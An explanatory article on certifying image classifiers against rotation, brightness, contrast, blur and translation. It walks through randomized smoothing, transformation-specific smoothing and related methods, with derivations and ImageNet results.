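# Certified robustness to rotation, brightness change and other known image corruptions, and the problem of unknown ones

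## What does it mean to certify a classifier against rotation or brightness change?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Such networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still change their answer when a photograph is altered in a way no human viewer would care about. The alteration can be a faint pattern of pixel noise designed by an attacker, or an everyday change such as a tilted camera, dimmer light or a lens slightly out of focus.

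Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that a specified kind of change to an image cannot change a classifier's output. Much of their work concerns small changes to pixel values. Rotation, brightening and blur need different treatment because they change many pixel values a lot without changing what the picture shows. A photograph of a car still shows a car after a ten-degree rotation. Such changes are usually called semantic transformations, and most of the central results on them date from 2019 to 2022.

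Some notation helps to pin down what the proofs establish. Write x for the image and a for the parameter of the change, such as an angle in degrees or an amount of added brightness. Then φ(x, a) is the altered image, so that φ(x, 10) might be x after a rotation of ten degrees. Let S be the set of values that a may take, say every angle from −30 to 30. The transformation and its allowed range together make up a transformation family. For a classifier h, a certificate at the image x is a proof that

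h(φ(x, a)) = h(x) for every a in S.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues state their goal in this form in *TSS* (2020, published 2021). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a more general definition, which requires the prediction to stay the same across some set of altered images around x. The set could be all rotations of x up to 30 degrees, or all images within a certain pixel distance of x.

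The formula doesn't include the true label, so even a useless classifier that answers "panda" to everything has a valid certificate for every image and every S. The formula also doesn't cover changes outside S, such as a rotation of 31 degrees or fog. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) describe guarantees for rotation or brightness as covering "seen (or known)" corruptions, in contrast to the unseen ones that a model may encounter in use.

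### Trying many values, and proving all of them

Testing a classifier on a sample of rotated images doesn't prove that it is robust to every rotation in a range. Suppose it gives the same label for an image rotated to each whole degree from −30 to 30, which takes 61 tests. It could still give a different label at 12.4 degrees. A finer grid narrows the gaps but can't close them, because angles form a continuum, and Li and colleagues rule out grid search as a general method of proof for this reason. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, because there are only finitely many of them and testing every one is a proof.

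The two approaches produce different scores. Empirical accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under the corruptions or attacks that somebody actually tried, so it depends on how thoroughly they searched for failures. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary network on a collection of small colour images, changing contrast and brightness together by up to 40% each. Its accuracy was 21.0% when the values were chosen at random and 9.6% under adaptive attacks, which search the same range for harmful values. Neither result rules out a better search that would lower the accuracy further.

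Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that are certified over the whole stated range. No attack inside the range can push the classifier's accuracy below this figure. The figure may well be too pessimistic, because most methods that scale to large networks sometimes fail to produce a certificate even when no harmful change exists. The accuracy under the worst possible change therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the lowest empirical accuracy.

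How much any of this matters in practice depends on how badly ordinary networks do, and under brightness changes some do very badly. Li and colleagues measured this on three standard collections:

- MNIST consists of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as "dog" and "truck".
- ImageNet consists of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers commonly crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

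They took 500 test images from each and used networks without any defence. A brightness change of 40% here means adding or subtracting up to 0.4 at every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Collection | Brightness range | Accuracy on unchanged images | Under random changes | Under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50% | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 88.6% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
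| ImageNet | ±40% | 74.4% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

On ImageNet, the network's correct answers fell from 372 out of 500 to 98. (The paper's running text gives the accuracy under random changes as 21.8% instead of 19.6%, a difference too small to matter here.) The digit classifier's accuracy barely changed under a wider range of shifts, so not every classifier has this weakness. The test is also a little artificial. Li and colleagues apply the shift without the cutoff at black and white that an image file would impose, which may make the altered images less like the network's training images than a badly exposed photograph would be.

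The problem also occurs outside laboratory datasets. In the slides for *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues point to failures that DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool, found on Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform.

### Randomized smoothing with pixel noise

Several of the proofs for semantic transformations adapt randomized smoothing, a technique first developed for small pixel changes. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the exact guarantee that later papers start from.

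Randomized smoothing starts with any trained network f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each copy, runs f on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. This procedure defines the smoothed classifier g, and the certificate applies to g, not to f. The noise for each pixel value is drawn independently from a smoothing distribution, here a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

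The reason that voting leads to a proof is that nearby images have nearly the same noisy copies. Picture the copies of x as a cloud of points around x. If somebody adds a small change δ to the image, the cloud shifts by δ, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Suppose f assigns the label "panda" to a share pA of the old cloud. Its share of the new cloud may be lower, but only by so much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all base classifiers with the share pA around x, the one that loses the most "panda" votes under the shift is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift its share is

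Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Capital Φ (no relation to the transformation φ) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the Euclidean or L2 length of the change: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the root. The share stays above one half, and "panda" keeps winning, as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). If one also knows an upper bound pB on the share of the runner-up class, the radius becomes

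R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

An L2 certificate guarantees that no change shorter than R can alter the prediction, whatever its pattern. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 levels of an ordinary image file, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The procedure estimates pA by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, it runs as follows.

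1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most frequent label. This is only a guess at the winner.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label comes up.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on pA, by a standard statistical method whose chance of giving too high a bound is at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise assume that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so that pB = 1 − pA. The formula then shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

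The last step's assumption that all the remaining votes go to one rival reduces the radius only slightly, because in practice most of them do. In an example from the slides by Li and colleagues, the vote shares are 0.80 for panda, 0.15 for monkey and 0.05 for cat. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.47 and the shortened one about 0.42 (my calculation, ignoring the small loss from sampling).

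The guarantee is statistical. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant. Also, g is an idealisation with infinitely many votes, while a working system takes a finite vote and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius might still force many abstentions, even though the ideal classifier would not change its answer.

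Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "panda". The true share could still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound at a 0.1% error rate is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 3.8, so the certified radius with 100,000 samples cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that outputs "panda" for every image. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ. More samples raise this limit only slowly. By the same formula, a radius of 5σ would take around 24 million samples per image.

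Their ImageNet results show this ceiling. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier labelled 57% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 46% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 29% at radius 1.5. At radius 2.0 it was zero, because the largest radius that could be certified was 3.8 × 0.5 = 1.9. Better training has since raised certified accuracy at many radii, but it does not change the ceiling, which depends only on the noise level, the number of samples and the error rate.

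The samples also take a lot of computing time. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Plain prediction is much faster, since a hundred votes are usually enough.

The proof holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean photographs tends to classify noisy ones haphazardly. Then pA is low and the radius is tiny or absent. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the same Gaussian noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the need for a noise-aware network among the method's main limitations. A newer approach, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) follows, places a separate denoising model in front of the classifier.

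### Why a pixel-distance certificate misses a change of brightness

An L2 certificate covers every pattern of pixel change below its radius. This includes brightness changes, but only those too slight for anyone to see.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Brightening it by 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale adds 0.4 to each value, so the L2 length of the change is 0.4 times the square root of 150,528, or about 155. The largest radius that smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples can certify is about 1.9, roughly 80 times smaller. Even a brightening of 0.1 moves the image by about 38.7, according to the slides by Li and colleagues. Capping pixel values at white would shorten these distances for pale pictures, but for an ordinary photograph they would still be far larger than the largest certifiable radius.

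A radius of 1.9 covers a brightness change of up to 1.9 divided by 388, or about 0.005, which is a little over one level out of 255.

Adding more noise does not solve this. Since the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, a radius of 155 requires a σ of about 41, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Noise that strong would leave nothing of the photograph. The formula for R also cannot be improved using the votes alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares around x whose smoothed version gives a different answer after the change. The votes under Gaussian pixel noise are therefore enough to certify an L2 ball, but nothing beyond it. The smoothed classifier might still cope well with a brighter picture, but this cannot be proved from those votes.

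The distance of 155 is so large because it includes the same small change 150,528 times, once for each pixel value. Yet brightening a picture takes only one number, and rotating it takes only one angle. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore moved the certificate from pixel space to the space of the parameter, for example the rotation angle. For brightness, the corresponding step is to draw random brightness shifts instead of random pixel noise and to measure the radius along the brightness scale, where a change of 0.4 has length 0.4.

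## How is a guarantee for brightness, contrast, blur or translation computed?

Li and colleagues' method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), randomizes the parameter of the transformation instead of the pixels. For each copy of the image x, it draws a random value ε, such as a brightness shift, and the smoothed classifier g takes its vote over the transformed copies φ(x, ε).

The brightness-adjusted copies are far apart in pixel distance, but each is a darker or lighter version of the same photograph, and a network can learn to recognise nearly all of them.

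### When two changes merge into one

Suppose an attacker brightens x by 0.3 before the classifier receives it. The classifier then adds its own random shifts to the brightened image. A shift of 0.1 on top of 0.3 gives the same picture as a single shift of 0.4 on the original, so the classifier still votes on copies of the original image, but with shifts centred on 0.3 instead of zero. The attacker has only moved the smoothing distribution by a known amount. Probability theory tells us how much this can change the vote, and the answer doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

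This argument needs the attacker's change and the classifier's change to merge into a single change of the same kind. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if, for every parameter α, there is a function γ_α such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)) for every image x and every β.

The function γ_α must also be smooth and one-to-one, so that it turns one probability density into another. If γ_α(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is additive, provided that pixel values are not clipped at black and white between the two shifts. Rotation of a digital image isn't even resolvable, because each rotation has to interpolate between pixels.

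### How far the votes can move

Let f0 be the probability density of the classifier's random parameter, and let f1 be its density after the attacker's change. As with pixel noise, sampling gives a lower bound pA on the share of "panda" votes under f0 and an upper bound pB on the runner-up's share. The guarantee must hold for the worst possible arrangement of those votes over the copies.

The worst arrangement puts the "panda" votes on parameter values that are common under f0 and rare under f1. To construct it, rank all parameter values by the ratio f1/f0, lowest first. Then give the label "panda" to values from the bottom of the ranking upwards until their total probability under f0 reaches pA. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, implies that no other arrangement leaves "panda" with a smaller share under f1. Write ξ(pA) for that smallest share. The same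 reasoning limits the runner-up to a share of at most 1 − ξ(1 − pB) after the attack. "Panda" is therefore certain to keep winning if

ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

This theorem, from Li and colleagues, holds for any two distributions with densities. Their corollary applies it to resolvable transformations by taking the density of γ_α(ε) as f1. If the inequality holds, g gives the same label for φ(x, α) as for x. The result of Cohen and colleagues is the special case in which the transformation adds Gaussian noise to the pixels.

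### Brightness, with numbers

Suppose the brightness shifts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the base classifier labels 90% of the shifted copies "panda". If an attacker brightens the image, the ratio f1/f0 rises with the size of the shift, so the worst base classifier outputs "panda" for every shift below some threshold and another label for every shift above it. The threshold must be 0.4 × 1.28, or about 0.51, for 90% of the shifts to lie below it.

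If the attacker brightens the image by 0.4, the shifts centre on 0.4, and about 61% of them still fall below 0.51. "Panda" wins. The vote is tied only when the attacker's shift reaches 0.51, so this is the certified range. In general, if all the other votes go to one rival, the certificate covers every shift α with

|α| < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The formula is the same as for pixel noise, but σ and α are now amounts of brightness.

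| Share of copies with the winning label | Certified brightness range, for σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 80% | ±0.34 |
| 84.1% | ±0.40 |
| 90% | ±0.51 |
| 99% | ±0.93 |

A guarantee for ±0.4 therefore requires a lower bound on pA of more than 84.1%. One vote count is enough for every shift in the range, because the condition becomes harder to meet as |α| grows, so only the largest shift needs checking. The sampling limit described earlier, about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies, does not matter here because it comes to 1.5, which is more than the full distance from black to white.

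On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 70.0% of the test images over the ±0.4 range with this noise level. The smoothed classifier labelled 72.2% of the unchanged images correctly, only slightly below the 74.4% for an undefended network. Widening the range to ±0.5 raises the required share of votes to 89.4%, but almost all the certified images already had that share, so the same model's certified accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, or two images out of 500.

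### Why blur calls for a different kind of noise

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights that follow a bell curve. This operation is called convolution, and convolving two bell curves gives a third whose variance is the sum of theirs. Blur is therefore additive if the parameter α is the squared radius of the bell curve (its variance) rather than the radius itself. For example, a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

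The squared blur radius also cannot be negative, so the random blur must come from a distribution over positive numbers. Li and colleagues compared three: a uniform distribution from zero to some maximum, a Gaussian folded over at zero, and an exponential distribution.

For the exponential distribution, the worst case is easy to work out. Let m be the mean of the random blur. An attacker who has already blurred the image by α ensures that the total blur in every copy is at least α. Copies with less blur drop out of the vote, and all the others become more frequent by the same factor, e^(α/m). At worst, every wrong vote was among the copies that remain, so the share of wrong votes can grow from 1 − pA to (1 − pA)e^(α/m). The winning label is safe while this product is below one half, which means

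α < −m ln(2(1 − pA)).

The theorem gives corresponding limits for the other two distributions. The table compares them at the same standard deviation of 10, which is also the mean of the exponential distribution.

| Share of copies with the winning label | Exponential | Folded Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.2 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 16.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 99% | 39.1 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
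| 99.9% | 62.1 | 43.4 | 17.3 |

*Largest squared blur radius that the theorem certifies.*

The choice of distribution makes little difference at low vote shares, but at high ones the exponential distribution certifies a much larger radius than the others, while the uniform distribution can never certify more than half its width. This comparison assumes that a network recognises the copies equally well under all three distributions, which need not be true. But when Li and colleagues tested a separate model for each distribution on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the exponential distribution gave the largest average certified radius on all three datasets.

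### Contrast and brightness together

A joint change of contrast and brightness has two parameters, k and b. Li and colleagues write it as e^k(x + b): add b to every pixel value, then multiply by e^k. A 40% cut in contrast means e^k = 0.6. If an attacker applies (k, b) and the classifier then applies its own random pair (k′, b′), the result is

e^k′(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k + k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

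The right-hand side is a single change of the same kind, with parameters k + k′ and b + e^(−k)b′, so the combination is resolvable. It is not additive, because the classifier's brightness shift b′ is multiplied by e^(−k). After a 40% cut in contrast, e^(−k) is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the random brightness shifts act on the original image as if they were spread 1.67 times as widely.

The attacker has therefore changed both the width and the centre of the smoothing distribution, and putting both changes into the corollary at once gives expressions that nobody can solve by hand. Li and colleagues handle the changes one at a time. They choose independent Gaussian distributions for k and b, with standard deviations σ and τ, and introduce an intermediate distribution with the new width but the old centre.

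1. Allow for the change of width. When contrast falls, the worst base classifier outputs the winning label only for brightness shifts close to zero, so that wider shifts lose votes on both sides. The guaranteed share drops from pA to 2Φ(e^kΦ⁻¹((1 + pA)/2)) − 1. A similar formula covers a rise in contrast.
2. Allow for the change of centre. With the reduced share in place of pA, the label is safe if √((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) is below Φ⁻¹ of that share.

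For example, suppose both standard deviations are 0.4 and 95% of the copies have the winning label. An attacker adds 0.2 to the brightness and then cuts the contrast by 20%. The change of width lowers the guaranteed share from 0.95 to 0.88, and Φ⁻¹(0.88) is about 1.19. The square root in the second step is 0.69, which is less than 1.19, so the label is safe.

By the same calculation, adding a 40% contrast cut to a brightness shift of 0.4 raises the share of copies that must have the winning label from 84.1% to about 99.7%. To cover a whole rectangle of contrast and brightness values, Li and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition that they only have to check at two of the rectangle's corners.

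### Translation, and the width of the noise

Translation by whole pixels is additive if the software fills the empty border with a mirror image of the picture. Li and colleagues draw horizontal and vertical shifts from a Gaussian distribution and round them to whole pixels. The certified range is again σΦ⁻¹(pA), measured as straight-line distance.

The goal was to certify shifts of up to 100 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, and the result depended heavily on σ. With σ = 20, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 0.0%, although the classifier still labelled 70.0% of unchanged images correctly. No image could have passed because of the sampling limit. With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote can certify a shift of at most about 3.8 × 20 = 76 pixels.

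With σ = 30, the limit rises to 114 pixels, and certified accuracy was 50.0%, the value in the paper's main results. But an image can be certified for a range of 100 pixels only if at most 43 of 100,000 votes are wrong, before accounting for sampling error. With σ = 40, about 620 can be wrong, and certified accuracy rose to 55.4%.

Certified accuracy for blur was also 0.0% when the exponential noise had a mean of 5, but the sampling limit doesn't explain this. The target was a squared radius of 36, and this noise could in principle certify up to about 44. But certifying 36 requires a vote share of 99.96%, which evidently no correctly labelled test image reached. With a mean of 10, the required share is 98.6%, and certified accuracy was 51.6%. With a mean of 20, the required share drops to 91.7%, yet certified accuracy fell to 48.4% because the network had to classify much blurrier images.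 Its accuracy on unchanged images fell from 63.4% to 59.2% to 53.2% as the mean rose from 5 to 10 to 20.

Wider noise lets the same vote margin certify a larger range of changes, but it also makes the correct class less likely to win by that margin. The noise level matters unusually little for brightness. Certified accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 70.2% at all three noise levels that Li and colleagues tried.

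### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the main ImageNet results for resolvable transformations. Li and colleagues trained each base classifier on images with the same random changes they used for smoothing.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | TSS under adaptive attacks | Undefended network under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
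| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| All four together | blur up to 10, translation up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

For brightness and blur, certified accuracy is within one percentage point of accuracy under attack, so the certificates can hardly improve without a better classifier. For translation, the gap is 19 points. Either the attacks missed many harmful shifts or, more likely, the certificate requires a near-unanimous vote, which is much more agreement than a correct prediction needs.

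Translation is also the one case where smoothing has a simple alternative, which is to check every shift. There are only about 31,400 whole-pixel shifts within 100 pixels, so running an ordinary classifier on all of them would take less than a third of the 100,000 runs that smoothing needs. Li and colleagues report 43.2% certified accuracy for VeriVis, a 2017 method based on such enumeration. TSS does better at 50.0%, but the gap is smaller than it is for brightness, where enumeration is impossible.

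For the combination of all four changes, Li and colleagues draw the blur from an exponential distribution and everything else from Gaussians. Let α be the squared blur radius, m the mean of the random blur, and p the guaranteed vote share after the correction for contrast. Let D be the combined size of the other changes, each divided by its standard deviation, squared and added under a square root. Their condition then amounts to

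(1 − p)e^(α/m) < 1 − Φ(D).

Blur increases the share of wrong votes on the left, and the other changes reduce the share that the certificate can tolerate on the right, so they all shrink the same margin. Certified accuracy is therefore only 32.8%, even though each range is much smaller than in the single-change tests. Li and colleagues mostly keep to one or two changes at a time because, they argue, longer combinations produce images that even people struggle to recognise.

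### Replacing the hand-made derivations

The trick with the intermediate distribution works for contrast and brightness, but another combination may need a new trick. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023; published at ECAI 2024) replaces this step with a numerical procedure that applies to any resolvable transformation or combination of them.

Their approach is to limit how fast the vote share can fall as the attacker gradually increases the change. Let h be the share of votes for the correct label, which must be above one half on the unaltered image. The procedure finds two functions such that the slope of h is never steeper than p(h)g(β), where p depends only on the current share and g only on the attacker's current parameter β. One then adds up these slopes along a path from the unaltered image to the largest change of interest. Let F(h) be the integral of 1/p(h), and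 G(β) the integral of g along the path. The label is safe all along the path if

G(β) < F(1/2) − F(1 − h).

For an additive transformation with Gaussian noise, F(h) is σΦ⁻¹(h) and G(β) is |β|, so the condition becomes |β| < σΦ⁻¹(h), which is the TSS formula. For transformations that are harder to analyze, a computer estimates p and g. At each point on a grid of parameter values, it draws random samples, sorts them by how strongly their probability responds to a small further change, and assigns votes from the top of the list. This is the same worst-case ranking as in the theorem of Li and colleagues, applied to a very small step. The estimation took 3 to 200 seconds per transformation on ImageNet and doesn't have to be repeated for each image.

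This makes it possible to certify robustness to gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power and so brightens or darkens the mid-tones. Gamma correction is resolvable because applying two exponents in succession is the same as applying their product once. Korzh and colleagues certified 66% of ImageNet test images for exponents from 1 to 2, compared with 54% for a 2021 method by Muravev and Petiushko designed for such multiplicative changes.

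They also compared their method with TSS, using 1,000 random copies per image.

| Change on ImageNet | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Contrast and brightness | contrast × 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Gaussian blur | parameter 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Translation | ±56 pixels in each direction | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |

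The most striking differences are in the last two rows, but they are hard to attribute to the new theory. Translation is additive, with or without a brightness shift, and for additive changes with Gaussian noise the two methods should give the same certificate from the same votes. The differences probably come from training, implementation or how each method was run over the range. The three-point gain for contrast and brightness is more informative, because the slope bound differs from the two-step argument in that case. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, that gain was about two points (85.5% against 83.4%), while TSS was slightly ahead on blur.

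Results for longer combinations are modest. Korzh and colleagues certified 20% of ImageNet images for all four changes together, with translation limited to 3 pixels, brightness to ±0.1 and contrast to ±5%. They give no TSS figure for these ranges, but Li and colleagues had already reported 32.8% with larger translation, brightness and contrast changes and far more copies per image. Contrast combined with translation reached only 9%. Korzh and colleagues attribute this to "over-smoothing", where the random changes are so strong that the correct label often gets less than half of the votes, which makes a certificate impossible.

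General Lipschitz is also less rigorous than TSS. TSS evaluates exact formulas, so its only uncertainty is in the vote count. General Lipschitz adds a second uncertainty because it estimates the slope limits by sampling and interpolation. Korzh and colleagues analyse the resulting error and show that the curves hardly change with more samples, but a strict proof has to include that error in the certificate.

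### A later use in watermarking

*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing over parameters beyond ordinary image classification to invisible watermarks, which identify an image's owner. A network decodes a hidden 100-bit message from the image, and a check accepts or rejects it depending on how many bits match. Together these steps form a classifier with two labels, so the voting argument also applies to them.

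To cover shifts, scaling, shearing and rotation, they add Gaussian noise to the six coefficients that determine where each pixel moves. The certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(pA), by a theorem from DeformRS, a 2022 method for certifying robustness to image deformations. Certified accuracy averaged 98.77% across two image collections, two watermarking systems and three noise levels.

That figure is hard to compare with the much worse ones on ImageNet, because it comes from a choice between two labels instead of 1,000 and Zhang and colleagues report no minimum radius for it. Their strongest noise had σ = 0.03, so the radii can't have been large. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies certifies a total change in the coefficients of only about 0.11. If the coefficients measure departures from the original image, this is a stretch of about 11% in one direction.

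## How is rotation certified, when two small rotations do not equal one large one?

A digital image has colour values only at the points of a square grid. To rotate an image, software computes which point of the original should end up at each pixel of the new image. That point usually lies between the original pixels because the rotated grid doesn't line up with the original one, so the software estimates its colour from the pixels around it.

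The usual method is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Suppose the point lies a fraction u of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction v of the way from the lower row to the upper one. Its value is then

(1 − u)(1 − v)p₀₀ + u(1 − v)p₁₀ + (1 − u)v p₀₁ + uv p₁₁,

where p₀₀ is the lower left pixel, p₁₀ the lower right, p₀₁ the upper left and p₁₁ the upper right. For example, after a rotation of 15 degrees, the pixel ten places to the right of the centre gets its colour from a point 9.66 columns and 2.59 rows away from the centre. The four pixels around that point contribute 14%, 27%, 20% and 39%.

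A second rotation of 15 degrees averages pixel values that the first has already averaged, so the result is blurrier than a single rotation of 30 degrees. The same effect appears when a row of pixels slides sideways. If the row is black except for one white pixel, with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, sliding it half a pixel to the right with interpolation gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 0. Another half-pixel slide gives 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, while a single slide by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two half-pixel slides put the white spot in the right place but spread it over three pixels, and the two final rows are 0.61 apart in L2 distance. Fischer and colleagues point out that rotating a picture by some angle and then by its negative does not return the original either.

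Because two small rotations do not equal one large one, the argument used for brightness, where the attacker's shift and the classifier's random shift combine into a single shift, fails for rotation. If an attacker submits a picture rotated by 15 degrees and the classifier rotates it again at random, the vote is taken over pictures that have been interpolated twice. The randomly rotated copies of the original were interpolated only once, so the votes on them don't guarantee anything about the vote on the attacker's picture.

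### Many small certificates in a row

Li and colleagues solve this by going back to Gaussian pixel noise. An L2 certificate is far too small to cover a rotation of 30 degrees, but it may cover the difference between a picture rotated by 12 degrees and the same picture rotated by 12.05. Certificates placed closely enough along the range of angles together cover all of it.

They call a transformation φ differentially resolvable if a resolvable transformation ψ can turn the image at one parameter value into the image at any other:

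φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ), where δ may depend on x, α and β.

For rotation, ψ adds a pixel difference, so δ = φ(x, α) − φ(x, β). One could write almost any change to an image this way, so the definition alone proves nothing. The definition becomes useful when δ is small for nearby values of α and β, as it is for rotation and scaling.

The certificate for an image x and a range of angles S takes four steps.

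1. Build a smoothed classifier g from the base classifier with Gaussian pixel noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Rotate x to N evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N across the range.
3. At each of these angles, collect votes on noisy copies of the rotated image, check that the correct label wins, and convert its vote share into an L2 radius. Let R be the smallest of the N radii.
4. Prove that every rotated image in the range lies within R of one of the N sampled images.

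The quantity to bound in the last step is the interpolation error

M = max over α in S of the smallest ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖.

If M is below R, the label is the same at every angle in S. For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the lowest vote share at any sampled angle is 90%. Then R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and every rotated image must be within 0.64 of the nearest sampled one. This requirement is strict, because a difference of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture changes each value by less than half a level out of 255.

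A rotation moves parts of the picture out of the frame and leaves gaps at the corners that the software has to fill. Li and colleagues therefore black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This removes about 21% of a square picture, but the result no longer depends on how the software fills the gaps.

The finished classifier adds only random pixel noise to the image before voting, with no random rotation. During training, however, Li and colleagues both rotate the images and add Gaussian noise.

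### Bounding the error between sampled angles

The interpolation error is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so it cannot be computed exactly. Li and colleagues compute an upper limit on it using a second, finer level of sampling.

Two neighbouring sampled angles might be 12 and 12.1 degrees. The computer rotates the image to n closely spaced angles between them, then measures the squared L2 distance from each of these images to the images at 12 and 12.1 degrees. This only requires comparing pixel values, so it doesn't involve the neural network.

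The distance could still peak between two of the finer angles. To bound that peak, Li and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the squared distance never changes by more than L times the change in angle. If two neighbouring fine angles are h apart, then between them the squared distance can rise at most Lh/2 above the average of its values at those two angles. Their formula adds Lh instead, which is valid but slightly looser than necessary.

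Suppose the highest average in the range is 0.30 and Lh is 0.05. Then the squared distance is at most 0.35, and the distance is at most about 0.59. This is less than the radius of 0.64 in the example above, so the image passes.

A valid L comes from the geometry of rotation. A small turn moves the source point of a pixel by the angle (in radians) times its distance from the centre of the image, and the interpolated colour changes fastest where neighbouring pixels differ most. For each pixel and colour channel, Li and colleagues therefore multiply four numbers:

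- the constant 2, which comes from squaring the distance;
- the pixel's distance from the centre;
- the largest colour difference within any of the small grid squares that the source point crosses during the turn;
- the largest colour value in those squares.

They add up these products over the image and take the largest sum across all gaps. An image with sharp edges far from the centre has a large L, and a uniformly grey image has an L of zero.

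The second level saves computation because rotating and subtracting pictures takes much less of it than collecting votes. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer angles in each gap. Over a range of 60 degrees, the sampled angles would be about 0.11 degrees apart. A single-level method with the same precision would need votes at about 111,000 angles instead of 556. At 10,000 noisy copies per angle, that makes 1.1 billion runs of the network per image instead of 5.6 million. Computing the error bound took less than two seconds per image on average, and because the bound depends only on the image, it can be reused for every model.

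Li and colleagues also save votes by stopping early. The proof only requires each radius to exceed M, so they draw noisy copies in batches and move to the next angle as soon as the lower bound on the radius exceeds M. If an angle still fails after 10,000 copies, they give up on the image, because one failure rules out a certificate.

The guarantee is still statistical. Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error per image and divide it equally among the N angles. But their published pseudo-code checks the bound again after every batch without dividing the allowance further among these checks. Each check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to pass, so the true error rate could be somewhat higher than 0.1%.

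### Scaling, and rotation combined with brightness

The same procedure works for scaling, which enlarges or shrinks the picture and also needs interpolation. But shrinking the picture exposes a black border, and pixels at the edge can turn black abruptly. No Lipschitz constant exists across such a jump. The number of jumps is at most the height plus the width of the image in pixels, so with enough sampled values, each gap between neighboring values contains at most one jump. Li and colleagues bound the error on each side of that jump separately.

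To add a brightness change of up to b₀, they add random brightness shifts with standard deviation σ_b to the pixel noise. The condition R > M then becomes

R > √(M² + (σb₀/σ_b)²).

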